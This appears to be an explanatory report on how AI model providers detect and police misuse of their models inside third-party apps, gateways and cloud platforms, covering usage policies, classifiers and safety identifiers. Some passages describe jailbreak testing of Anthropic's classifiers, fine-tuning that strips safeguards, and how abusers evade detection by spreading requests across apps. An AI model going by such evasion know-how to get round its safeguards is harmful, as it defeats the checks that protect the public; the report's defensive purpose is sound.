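# How AI Model Providers Can Oversee Misuse in Applications Built on Their Models

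## Who stands between a model provider and the person using its model?

Foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, are large AI models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many products. Model providers, the companies that train these models and offer access to them, run their own chat services. They also sell access to other businesses, which build the models into products such as tutoring apps, customer-service desks and tools for summarising contracts. A person using one of these products may not know which company's model writes the answers, and the model provider usually doesn't know who that person is.

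Software sends requests to a model and receives its answers through an API (application programming interface), while the model stays on computers run by the provider or a cloud company. An application builder is a company or person whose product uses the model for its own features. If the product adds little beyond a user interface and some instructions for the model, people in the industry tend to call it a wrapper. An intermediary, such as a router, gateway, cloud platform or reseller, passes other people's requests directly to the provider's model. The end user is the person or organisation that finally uses the model, however many companies are in between.

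Some builders also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on additional data so that it does better at a particular task or in a particular field. Nearly all builders work under a usage policy, the provider's rules on what its models may be used for. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit weapons development, fraud, harassment and academic dishonesty, among many other things.

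*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes between systems that a company builds in-house, systems that rely on another company's API, and systems that a developer builds or fine-tunes for a customer. Most oversight problems arise when a company relies on another company's API, and they are easiest to see by following a single request.

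### One request, from a pupil to a model

Suppose a sixteen-year-old pupil subscribes to a homework-help app. The company behind the app has a dozen employees and no model of its own. It buys access from a gateway, which offers many providers' models through one interface and sends one bill. The pupil pastes in an essay question and asks for 1,200 words that sound like a teenager. The app adds instructions telling the model to be a friendly tutor and keep to school subjects, then sends everything to the gateway. The gateway forwards it to the provider, the model writes the essay, and the essay goes back the same way in a few seconds.

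The pupil has a contract with the app, the app has one with the gateway, and the gateway has one with the provider, but there is normally no contract between the pupil and the provider. xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, states in an agreement for business customers that the right to build its API into a product creates no direct contractual relationship between xAI and that product's end users. The app's own position is less clear-cut. The *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) of OpenRouter, a real gateway, requires customers to accept each model provider's terms before they use the service and makes them solely responsible for any breach. The homework company therefore owes duties under the provider's terms even if the two firms have never been in contact. Customers can also bring their own API keys (the codes that identify an account), and those that do have an account with the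 provider as well. The provider's rules apply to the pupil only if the app passes them on. A contract term that requires the app to do so is called a flow-down clause. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) include a term of roughly this sort, which requires API customers to ensure that their end users also use the API only in line with its documentation.

A company's computers can handle a request without the company storing it or an employee reading it. All three companies handle the pupil's request, but they differ in what they store. The app can keep whatever its own privacy terms and the law allow. OpenRouter does not store prompts or answers by default, though it keeps metadata on every request, such as its length and how long the answer took. It also screens traffic for child sexual abuse material and may keep what the screening flags, and on certain routes either OpenRouter or the provider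 may retain any request to prevent abuse. OpenAI, the company furthest from the pupil, logs API prompts and answers by default for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and longer if required by law or needed for safety. Customers can apply to have their content left out of those logs.

The app, by contrast, knows the most about who the user is. It has the pupil's email address and perhaps a parent's card number, and it largely decides how much more to collect. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require that builders make users register and log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. The gateway knows the homework company and its billing details. The provider knows the gateway, may know the homework company, and receives at most a safety identifier, an optional code that tells one end user from another without naming anyone. The pupil might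 type a name into the essay, but a system of checks can't rely on that.

Every company in the chain can cut off access, but some can do it more selectively than others. The app can close only one pupil's account. The gateway can close the app's account. OpenRouter warns its customers that it or the model provider may suspend them for breaking a provider's terms, with or without notice, and that each provider keeps sole control over access to its model. The provider can also have its model refuse a particular request. But if the same pupil keeps coming back and the app sends no code identifying each user, the provider cannot single out that pupil, and the next step up is to sanction the app, which affects everyone who uses it.

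The provider cannot tell from the request alone whether it is misuse. If the pupil hands in the essay as original work, that is surely the academic dishonesty that OpenAI prohibits, but a teacher preparing a sample answer might send almost the same request. The app's developer, however, may know that the account belongs to a schoolchild.

### How the chain changes with the route

The table compares the gateway with three other ways the same homework app could reach a model. In all four, the app's developer is the only company likely to know who the pupil is.

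| Route | Who runs the model | Who can store the text | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Provider | App, gateway, provider | App, gateway, provider |
| Direct API access | Provider | App, provider | App, provider |
| Cloud platform that runs the model itself | Cloud company | App, cloud company | App, cloud company |
| Open weights on the builder's own machines | App | App | App |

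Direct API access is the simplest case. The homework company opens an account with the provider. The provider can identify and question this paying customer and suspend its account, but it still does not know who the pupil is.

A large cloud platform is often less transparent to the provider than direct access. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if an automated classifier has flagged it, and keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for the same period. AWS does not share the retained text with the model providers. It does the checking itself, writes to customers whose use looks suspect, and may suspend those who break the rules or fail to reply. Microsoft has a similar arrangement for the OpenAI models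 on its Foundry platform. OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts, and authorised Microsoft employees do any human review that is needed. If the homework app ran on either platform, OpenAI would depend on the cloud company to notice anything wrong.

A provider can still set conditions on what the cloud company does. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) requires 30 days' retention for the company's most capable models on every platform that offers them. Claude Fable 5.2 has been on Anthropic's *Covered Models* list since 9 November 2026, though some eligible businesses can get a temporary exemption from retention. Anthropic thus decides that somebody must be able to review the data, while AWS does the reviewing on Bedrock and enforces a related condition in its software. AWS's *Data retention* states that customers who have not agreed to human review by AWS cannot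 use Fable 5 or 5.1 on Bedrock.

When a business buys access to a model through a cloud platform, it is useful to ask who runs the model, because that company is in a position to watch the traffic. The company that bills the customer may be a different one. A business can buy Claude through Microsoft's Foundry, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states that Anthropic operates the model there and is the data processor. On Amazon's cloud, the arrangement varies by product. Anthropic handles the retained data for Claude Platform on AWS, while data from Bedrock stays with AWS.

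Fine-tuning can happen on several of these routes, and it mainly affects the model rather than the chain. Say the homework company trains the provider's model further on several thousand marked essays. The requests still go to whoever runs the model, but the model may no longer behave as it did when the provider tested it. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that such changes can add risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and that a developer can do either unintentionally. For example, a provider might train its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a later developer could override that training. The company hosting the fine-tuning can also check for problems at this stage. OpenAI does not offer its zero-retention option for fine-tuning jobs. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful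 responses and logs only whether each model is deployable.

A model has open weights when its provider publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. If the homework company runs a copy on its own machines, the provider sees none of the requests and has no access to withdraw. The provider can attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, but it will learn of a breach only if someone tells it. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop that the non-profit coalition held with the software platform GitHub, notes that many open models run on fairly cheap hardware, where nobody may be monitoring them directly, and that developers can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Some oversight is still possible, because many builders would rather rent machines than run their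 own, and a hosting company that runs an open model for them can monitor its use much as a provider could.

### Why neither end of the chain can do the job alone

For models without open weights, the central difficulty is that knowledge is split between companies. The provider, or the cloud company serving the model in its place, sees the content but doesn't know who the user is. The application builder may know who the user is, but it has less ability and less incentive to police its users.

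The means are weaker partly because many builders are small. Brown warns that some companies serving customers directly will lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A homework company with a dozen staff is unlikely to employ anyone who investigates abuse, and it sees only its own users. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and espionage campaigns that its systems detect only by looking across many requests. Someone who spread such requests over five apps would look unremarkable in each.

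The app's builder has little financial reason to ban the pupil, who pays for a monthly subscription, while the harm from a ghostwritten essay falls on the school. A builder whose whole product depends on one model does have a strong reason to avoid suspension, but that reason weakens if the provider is unlikely to notice the misuse. The provider also has a financial interest in allowing the requests, because it earns money on them.

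Some of the provider's ignorance about end users is deliberate and worth keeping. Sending the provider every end user's name with every prompt would close the gap, but it would also give a few companies a named record of what very large numbers of people ask, in confidence, of products they think of as somebody else's. OpenAI tells builders to scramble usernames and email addresses before using them as identifiers so that it does not receive identifying information.

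### Who is doing the misusing

How much the split matters depends on who is breaking the rules. The simplest case is misuse by the end user, such as when the pupil cheats or someone gets the homework app to write convincing scam emails. The builder could help the provider here, because it hasn't broken any rule on purpose and can find and close the user's account without harming anyone else.

Misuse by the application builder is harder to oversee, because the offender now runs any check that the provider has delegated to the builder. If the homework company advertises essays that teachers cannot detect, its users are doing what the product is for, so closing individual accounts would be pointless and the sensible target is the app. Each request may look no worse than the pupil's did, and the best evidence is in the app's advertising and the instructions it adds to every prompt.

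The remaining case is an intermediary that resells access without permission. It opens an account as if for its own use, then sells access to others, perhaps to people the provider has already banned or would never have accepted. The prompts may all be harmless, since the breach lies in who is allowed to send them, and the provider sees what looks like traffic from one busy customer. A stolen API key can produce much the same traffic, but then the account holder is a victim. OpenAI now requires intermediaries to get its approval in advance, though an application does not fall under this rule merely because it uses a model. Contracts do not always make clear what counts as resale. OpenRouter's agreement lets business customers make its service available to their own customers, but also forbids them to resell it or give third parties access. Presumably a homework app is allowed and reselling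 the bare connection is not, but an app that adds very little to the connection could fall into either category.

### The same problem in export controls

Governments have faced a version of this problem for decades. Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or transfer abroad of certain goods, software and technical knowledge, mostly those with military uses or with both civilian and military ones. Some transactions require a government licence, depending on what the item is, which country it is going to, who will receive it (the end user) and what they will do with it (the end use). The end user and end use can matter as much as the item, because the same vacuum pump could go to a food factory or a weapons programme. Re-export means shipping an exported item from one foreign country to another, and American rules can still apply to the item when that happens. Diversion means moving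 an item to an end user or end use that the seller or the law did not permit.

Export sales resemble model access because both can involve middlemen. A pump maker in Ohio may sell to a foreign distributor, which sells to a trading company, which sells to a laboratory the maker has never heard of. The maker understands the pump and knows the distributor, but only the trading company knows the laboratory, and it could lose the sale by asking too many questions. As with models, the buyer may lie about the purpose, the distributor may be careless or complicit, and a firm in the middle may exist only to hide the real customer. The model provider has one large advantage, however. The pump maker loses sight of the pump once it ships, whereas a model behind an API has to receive every new request before it can answer, so whoever runs it has another chance to check and refuse. This advantage largely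 disappears if the provider publishes the model's weights.

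## What do providers' usage policies require of application builders and intermediaries?

A pupil who uses a homework app has probably never seen the usage policy of the company whose model writes the essay. Providers still want their rules to apply to such users, and they try to ensure this through direct terms, flow-down clauses and pressure on the application builder.

### How a policy binds people who never signed it

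The simplest approach is for a policy to cover everyone. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products or services. That includes developers using the API, customers who get Claude through cloud platforms or authorised resellers, and end users of products that include Claude. Anthropic calls all of them "users", so its prohibitions apply both to a company that offers a homework app and to the pupils who use it.

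This has less legal force than it appears to, because the pupil normally has no contract with Anthropic and the app does not have to disclose whose model it uses. For someone like the pupil, the policy mostly gives notice of when Anthropic will stop answering, and Anthropic can stop answering without a contract.

A flow-down clause fills the gap, because the app can then close the pupil's account under a contract that the pupil did agree to. If the clause only requires the builder to pass on the wording, it will probably achieve little, since few users will read it. A clause that makes the builder responsible for what its users do, as OpenRouter's agreement does for its customers, gives the builder some reason to check for misuse.

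Several of Anthropic's rules have a similar effect without prescribing any wording. A builder may not give end users access that breaks Anthropic's policy on supported regions, so it has to know roughly where its users are. That policy also covers companies majority-owned from an unsupported region (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*, 2026). A builder is responsible for what its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) do through browsers and other tools. Anthropic also counts giving a previously banned person access as circumventing the ban, though a small builder normally cannot find out whom Anthropic has banned.

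Providers can enforce these rules by cutting off access to the model. Anthropic may warn customers, slow or limit their access, suspend them or terminate them. OpenAI also warns of lost access and other penalties, and lets people appeal. Suspension could end a company whose only product is a homework tutor, so such a company probably worries more about that than about a lawsuit. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, adds that once the policy expressly states a rule, a builder's customers and its own legal department can also hold that rule against the builder. For example, a school considering the homework app could ask how it complies with the rules on products for minors.

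### From application review to monitoring

OpenAI used to review applications before they reached the public. The changelog of its usage policies begins in February 2021 with an entry clarifying that developers could not build tools to generate tweets or Instagram posts. By November 2021, the policies covered uses that OpenAI would almost always approve and those it disallowed. OpenAI reorganised them under the heading "App Review" in March 2022 and divided the requirements by application category that June.

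OpenAI then ended the review in about two weeks. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for approval, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped the registration requirement and said it would monitor for violations using both automated and manual methods. The review had therefore ended before the rush of wrappers that followed ChatGPT's release three weeks later. The changelog gives no reason for the decision, but staff would probably have struggled to review every one of those products.

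Registration had given OpenAI a declared purpose for each application to compare with its traffic. Without registration, OpenAI has to infer a product's purpose from the requests. But a reviewer sees only what the developer chooses to describe. A company could register a revision aid in March and by May be advertising essays that teachers can't detect. Monitoring can at least show what the product actually does, if the requests reveal it.

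In February 2023 OpenAI merged its separate rules on use cases and content, and in January 2024 it added guidance for particular services. In October 2025 it replaced these with a single set of policies across its products. Builders are therefore subject to much the same prohibitions as ChatGPT users, and few lines in the current version address builders specifically. One of them forbids building or offering tools that give people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

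### Approval returns for intermediaries

Prior review came back in 2026, this time for services that let third parties directly access OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the announcement, *Broad access through consistent standards*, dated 21 October. Since 20 November, anyone who operates such a service, including a model-access intermediary, has needed OpenAI's review and approval first. An application does not need approval solely because it uses a model to power its features, but it still has to follow the other rules, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) points out.

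This is more manageable than the job OpenAI gave up in 2022, because there are far fewer gateways than applications. A single gateway can carry traffic from thousands of builders OpenAI has never dealt with.

According to EconoTimes, approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and address what they find, and align their enforcement. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives a fuller account of the announcement. According to the article, OpenAI distinguishes the protection trained into a model, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, from the protection that depends on systems and people around the model. The training works wherever the model runs, but monitoring and investigation work less well behind a gateway whose customers all share one key, unless the gateway sends safety identifiers.

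The duty to coordinate enforcement is the least clear of these. EconoTimes describes it as aligning enforcement across the approved companies' services, which could mean little more than that a gateway should treat the same abuse the same way everywhere. Huxiu takes it to mean that a user banned by one intermediary should not get in through another. Intermediaries would then need to recognise the same person, and scrambled identifiers are poorly suited to that. Two gateways' codes will match only if both have scrambled the same email address in the same way, and a banned user can easily open a new address. Unless OpenAI supplies another way to match users, the first reading seems closer to what gateways can do.

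Some intermediaries build their business on knowing little about their customers. amazee.ai's *Private AI Gateway for Secure & Regional LLM Access* advertises GPT and Claude models through a service that never logs or stores customers' data. Such a gateway can screen requests as they pass through, but it will struggle to investigate suspicions that arise later. The conflict with providers' policies is sharper at b.ai, a gateway founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun that offers blockchain login and anonymous payment. Huxiu reports that b.ai had more than two million users by early July 2026, and concludes that it will have to change a great deal or give up OpenAI's models.

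Huxiu also sees commercial motives. Some resellers use pools of cheap or stolen accounts and charge 5 to 30% of the official price, so OpenAI loses sales. Gateways also handle model outputs in bulk, and the same policy update tightened the ban on using those outputs to train competing models. Huxiu speculates that OpenAI prefers approving gateways to banning them because they reach customers it cannot easily serve and take on part of the cost of policing those customers. These motives don't make the rule a bad one, but they do suggest watching how small applicants fare, since a large gateway such as OpenRouter can afford investigators and may benefit if its smaller rivals cannot. OpenAI says it will base enforcement decisions on documented conduct and risk, and will reconsider a restriction if the service's behaviour or safeguards change enough, but Huxiu found no details of how it would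 do either.

### Where direct access begins

The policy does not define "directly access". One sensible test is whether the customer's own software can send any request it likes and receive the model's answers. If it can, the service is an intermediary, however it is marketed. If the service's operator decides what the model is used for and the customer receives a finished feature, the service is an application. The homework app is clearly an application, but it would become an intermediary if its developer started selling schools an endpoint (an address to which their own software could send requests) for any purpose they chose.

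It is harder to tell whether a chat app with a model picker needs approval. The user chooses a GPT model from a menu that also lists Claude and Gemini, then types any prompt. The model powers the app's chat feature, as the exemption requires, but that feature offers little beyond access to the model. If the app also hands out API keys, it surely needs approval. If it doesn't, users must type their requests by hand, which limits how much each can send. The wording still seems to favour requiring approval where users select a named OpenAI model and their prompts reach it almost unchanged. A builder could argue the opposite in good faith, so it would be sensible to ask OpenAI before launching.

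On an agent platform, the customer describes a task, and the platform supplies tools and memory and may call the model hundreds of times to finish it. This looks like an application, but some platforms let customers write an agent's full instructions and publish the agent for their own customers to use. Those platforms serve builders, which puts OpenAI one step further from the end user. The words "solely because" mean that using a model to power a feature does not exempt whatever else the platform offers.

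Many companies run a gateway for their own staff. They can install software such as Enterpilot's *GoModel*, an open-source gateway that connects to 39 providers through one endpoint and keeps audit logs. The company that installs the software, not Enterpilot, operates the gateway. Employees doing their jobs are probably not "third parties", so the company probably needs no approval. It is less clear whether contractors, franchisees, or students using a university's gateway count as third parties. Yet these gateways may be among the easiest to oversee, because the operator knows its users by name and may already log what they do.

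Huxiu believes that OpenAI could require gateways to get its approval even if they buy GPT access through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI would then be vetting businesses whose later conduct it could not check itself.

### Anthropic's requirements for products

Anthropic's usage policy has no comparable approval process for gateways, but it forbids reselling or proxying Claude through unauthorised means. It gives much more detail on what builders may offer and how. Its rules fall into three categories: Universal Usage Standards, which are prohibitions that apply to everyone; High-risk Use Case Requirements; and Additional Use Case Guidelines, which cover consumer chatbots, products for minors, agents and software listed in Anthropic's directories.

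Many of the universal prohibitions concern what an end user does, such as submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution, which would apply to the pupil. Others are aimed at builders, who may not use Claude to develop a product that relies on manipulative techniques to impair people's decisions, or to build or sell tools for deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The old policy already banned this, but the rules were scattered, so Anthropic gathered them into one section.

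Anthropic presents most of the update as clarification, but *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports some substantive changes. Political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting, and journalism is no longer on the list of high-risk uses.

The high-risk requirements apply when a product gives personal advice or makes decisions about someone in areas such as law, medicine, credit, insurance, housing and employment. Someone with relevant training or experience, and a licence if the law requires one, must review the recommendation before anyone relies on it. The reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation and remains responsible for the result. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

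Suppose the homework company releases a version for teachers. The list doesn't include marking a weekly essay, but it does include deciding whether a student has cheated and grading an exam that determines graduation, unless the exam is multiple-choice. If a teacher used the product to decide whether our pupil had cheated, a qualified person would have to review the finding, and the pupil would have to be told that an AI had helped produce it.

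The requirements do not cover general information, such as how a medical condition works, or internal drafts that stop short of the final recommendation. They are also lighter where the decision is entirely in the person's favour. For example, an insurer can pay a claim without human review where the law permits, but it cannot reduce one without that review. Skipping review for favourable decisions seems reasonable, since wrongly refusing a claim usually harms the individual more than wrongly paying one.

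Other requirements apply when Claude controls equipment that could hurt someone and no human approves each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time, and the equipment must go into a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment or a separate controller must enforce limits on speed, force, temperature or dose, whatever the model outputs.

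A consumer-facing chatbot, or an agent that communicates with people outside the business, must disclose that it is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface. Products that serve minors, such as the homework app, must also follow separate guidelines and applicable laws.

Anthropic would find some of these rules very hard to check from API traffic. If a clinic's software asks Claude for a diagnosis, the request and the answer may look the same whether a doctor studies the answer or the software sends it straight to the patient. It would be just as hard to check for a disclosure that appears only in the app's interface. To find out, Anthropic would have to try the product, question the builder, or wait for a complaint.

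OpenAI's policy covers much of the same ground but differs on several points that matter to builders.

| Matter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | Human review | Review by a qualified person, with exceptions for some favourable decisions, and disclosure to the individual |
| Disclosure that a chatbot is an AI | No general rule in the usage policy | Compulsory for consumer-facing chatbots |
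| Political campaigning | Banned | No general ban, but bans on deception and voter suppression |
| Law enforcement | Only with OpenAI's review and approval | Ban on making or suggesting criminal justice decisions |
| Gateways and routers | Prior review and approval | Ban on unauthorised resale and proxying |

Both companies also make exceptions. OpenAI can approve an otherwise prohibited use for a specific partner under specific conditions, and Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with certain government customers. So if an application appears to break the published rules, an outsider cannot be certain that it does.

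The differences also cause trouble for builders who reach several models through one gateway. A tool that writes campaign leaflets might be acceptable on Claude but prohibited on GPT. If the gateway switches models automatically when one is busy, the tool could break a rule without anyone at the company deciding to switch. The safest course is to follow the strictest policy among the models the gateway might use, or to turn off automatic switching.

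### Google's terms and an open-weight licence

Providers can also restrict who an application serves. In 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibited builders from using the API in any service that was directed at people under 18 or that they were likely to access. The homework app could not have used the API under those terms, however careful its safeguards. Anthropic allows such products if they meet extra conditions. Google's rule was much easier to check, because a reviewer could often see from an app's website that it was for schoolchildren, but it also excluded harmless products.

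A provider that releases a model's weights openly cannot later withdraw access, so it relies much more on flow-down clauses. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence (2022), under which the image-generating model Stable Diffusion was first released, has an unusually explicit one. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include the licence's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement, and must notify the next users that the restrictions apply. On paper, the restrictions therefore apply to everyone who later receives the model. The licence counts offering the model as a hosted service as distribution, so a company that runs it behind an API has the same duties.

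The licence also gives the licensor the right to restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that breaks its terms. This right has almost no practical effect on a copy running on somebody's own computer, because the licensor would have to identify the user and go to court.

### What providers disclose about enforcement

Outsiders can read these rules far more easily than they can find out how providers apply them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) surveyed the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. The developers disclosed little about how they enforced these restrictions. All the policies discussed above have changed since then or come from other years, so the count is mainly of historical interest.

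More recently, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor et al., 2025) scored major developers on how much they reveal about their models and business practices. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and the effects of that use. The index had added companies and changed some of its questions, so the drop does not necessarily mean that individual developers became more secretive. It also covers much more than usage policies. Still, a builder trying to judge how likely it is to lose access for a particular breach has little information beyond the policy's wording and public cases.

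## How can a provider detect misuse inside an application it does not run?

Providers look for misuse mainly in the text that passes through their models. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a process that starts with software checking a single request and can end with a whole application losing access.

### From a flagged request to a lost account

The first check is usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories or scores how likely it is to break a rule. Providers can run classifiers on requests, answers or both. Checking answers is useful because an innocent-looking request can still produce a dangerous answer. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company also uses blocklists, reasoning models (which work through a problem before reaching a verdict) and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

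OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by level of risk. If a user seems to be breaking the rules, OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs more checks, and the user receives the answer only if it passes.

One alarming request could be a joke or a misunderstanding, so OpenAI also looks at what an account does over time. If a builder's account repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the whole account loses access to the model. If the builder sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can instead block a single user when it is highly confident of a violation, but it currently cannot unblock an individual identifier.

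The procedure for OpenAI's specialised cybersecurity models is more lenient. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions, with an appeal for anyone who needs access back before a seven-day period ends. If a builder sends user identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings; otherwise, the builder may lose access for all its users. OpenAI says that it is still calibrating these systems and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

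OpenAI refers some cases to the authorities. It reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house. In ChatGPT, it may first warn a person who asks for such material, then suspend the account or remove it permanently, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for the 200-plus referrals, so it is hard to know whether that is a lot. When the suspect is using another developer's application, OpenAI may have only a code for the user to give the police, who would then have to ask the developer for a name.

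These checks focus on a few very serious harms. OpenAI says it currently blocks identifiers over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and its additional cybersecurity safeguards apply only to models it rates as High or Critical risk in that field. In November 2026 it said it monitors its models across most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). But monitoring most uses does not mean looking for every breach of the usage policy. For example, the pupil who asks the homework app for a 1,200-word essay is breaking OpenAI's rule on academic dishonesty but will very likely never be notified.

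### How accurate are the classifiers?

OpenAI's developer documentation gives no error rates for these checks. The best published figures come from Anthropic and concern the narrow task of stopping people from extracting dangerous weapons information from a chatbot.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate many examples of each. They used these examples to train one classifier to check requests and another to score answers as the model produces them. In a test with 10,000 artificially generated attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the system by about 24%.

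The researchers also paid people to try to break an earlier version. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one approach that worked on all ten forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. When Anthropic opened the improved version to the public in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused only 0.05% of production traffic.

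These results are good, but they probably overstate how well classifiers work in general. Weapons chemistry is a fairly distinctive subject, while a scam email can look almost exactly like a real one from a bank. The figures are also for individual conversations or requests, but a provider deciding whom to suspend has to judge people.

### A hundred abusers behind one key

Suppose a gateway serves 100,000 people through one API key, and 100 of them are abusers. The provider has a classifier that catches 95% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, but most providers would consider this a respectable classifier.

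| | Abusers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 500 | about 595 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 99,400 | about 99,405 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 595 flagged people, or 16%, are abusers. The classifier flags only a small fraction of innocent people, but there are 999 of them for every abuser, so most of the people it flags are innocent. If the gateway had ten abusers instead of a hundred, only about 2% of the people flagged would be abusers. In either case, a provider that treated a flag as proof of abuse would be wrong most of the time.

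How the provider can respond to the flags depends on whether it can tell users apart. Without identifiers, the whole gateway looks like one caller, as Huxiu points out. The provider can refuse individual requests, but it can't tell whether 600 flags came from 600 people or from one person. It also can't ban individual users. It can only ban the key, which stops all 100 abusers but also cuts off 99,900 people who did nothing wrong.

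If the gateway sends a safety identifier for each user, the provider can review the 595 flagged users instead. At 15 minutes each, this would take one reviewer nearly four weeks, which is feasible for a large company. Suspending all 595 without review would be quicker and do far less damage than banning the key, but about five innocent people would lose access for every abuser. Neither option would catch the five abusers the classifier missed.

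The example assumes error rates per person, but errors per request add up quickly. Suppose each innocent user sends 200 requests a month and the classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests. If the mistakes are independent, each user has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag, and about 9,500 innocent people will get one. Requiring three flags before anyone investigates reduces that to about 15 people. This strongly favors acting on repeated flags, as OpenAI does.

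However, a classifier's mistakes are not really independent. A toxicology student will ask about poisons all term and may trip the same classifier every week, so counting flags will not show that the student is innocent. A person has to look at the requests, or the application's builder has to explain who the student is.

### What the builder can add

The safety identifier is the easiest help a builder can offer. The builder makes one by running its own ID for the user, or the user's email address, through a hash function, which always turns the same text into the same fixed-length code and is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session code instead, but that code can't show whether the same person returns tomorrow.

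Gateways can pass these codes along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that its gateway forwards the builder's code to whichever company serves the request, in the field that OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta expects. The code stays with the request if the gateway switches to another model because the first is busy. OpenRouter uses the builder's code to create its own scrambled identifier and never forwards the original. When a builder sends no code, all of its users share one identity with the model provider, and OpenRouter warns that a block triggered by one user can affect the builder's whole account. Builders therefore have a self-interested reason to send identifiers, which may encourage adoption more than an appeal to safety would. Approved gateways also need the identifiers for the investigations that OpenAI's new rules require.

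Builders can also check requests themselves. OpenAI offers a free moderation tool that scores text for harmful content, and a builder can ask for those scores in the same call that generates the answer. Builders can also limit what users can type. A homework app that makes pupils choose a subject and a task from menus leaves less room for misuse than one with an empty text box, though it may also teach less well.

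A builder's own classifier can apply rules that would not make sense across all of a provider's traffic. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that applies whatever written policy the builder gives it. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces six ready-made policies for it, on subjects such as dangerous challenges, harmful body ideals and romantic or violent roleplay. Builders can use them to filter messages as they arrive or to examine stored ones later. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their own products. The homework company could add a rule against writing complete essays to a set length, which would mostly flag copywriters if OpenAI applied it to all its traffic.

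The homework company may know from the sign-up form that a user is sixteen, but OpenAI can't learn this from the safety identifier, which is only a string of characters. The company itself has to act on the user's age, by choosing stricter filters or telling the model that it is talking to a teenager. Registration and payment details also make it harder for a blocked user to come back. OpenAI asks builders to have some control of this kind, because blocking an identifier achieves little if the same person can immediately get a new one.

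People can notice misuse that leaves no clear trace in the text. OpenAI advises builders to provide an easy way to report problems, such as an email address, and to have a person read the reports. Non-users should probably be able to send reports too. A teacher who receives thirty oddly similar essays can spot the problem more easily than anyone at OpenAI, but may not have an account with the app.

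### One abuser, several applications

Suppose someone uses the homework app, a translation app and a coding assistant for the same fraud. All three run on the same provider's model and send it safety identifiers. The homework app creates its identifier by scrambling the person's email address, the translation app uses its internal customer number, and the coding assistant uses a username, so the provider receives three unrelated codes. If the activity under each code is only slightly suspicious, none may reach the threshold for review. If the provider blocks one code, the person can still use the other two apps.

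Even within one application, OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over between its APIs, so a builder that offers both text and voice has to send the same code to each API. That is easy to fix because one company controls both codes, but linking users across companies would require the companies to agree on a common code.

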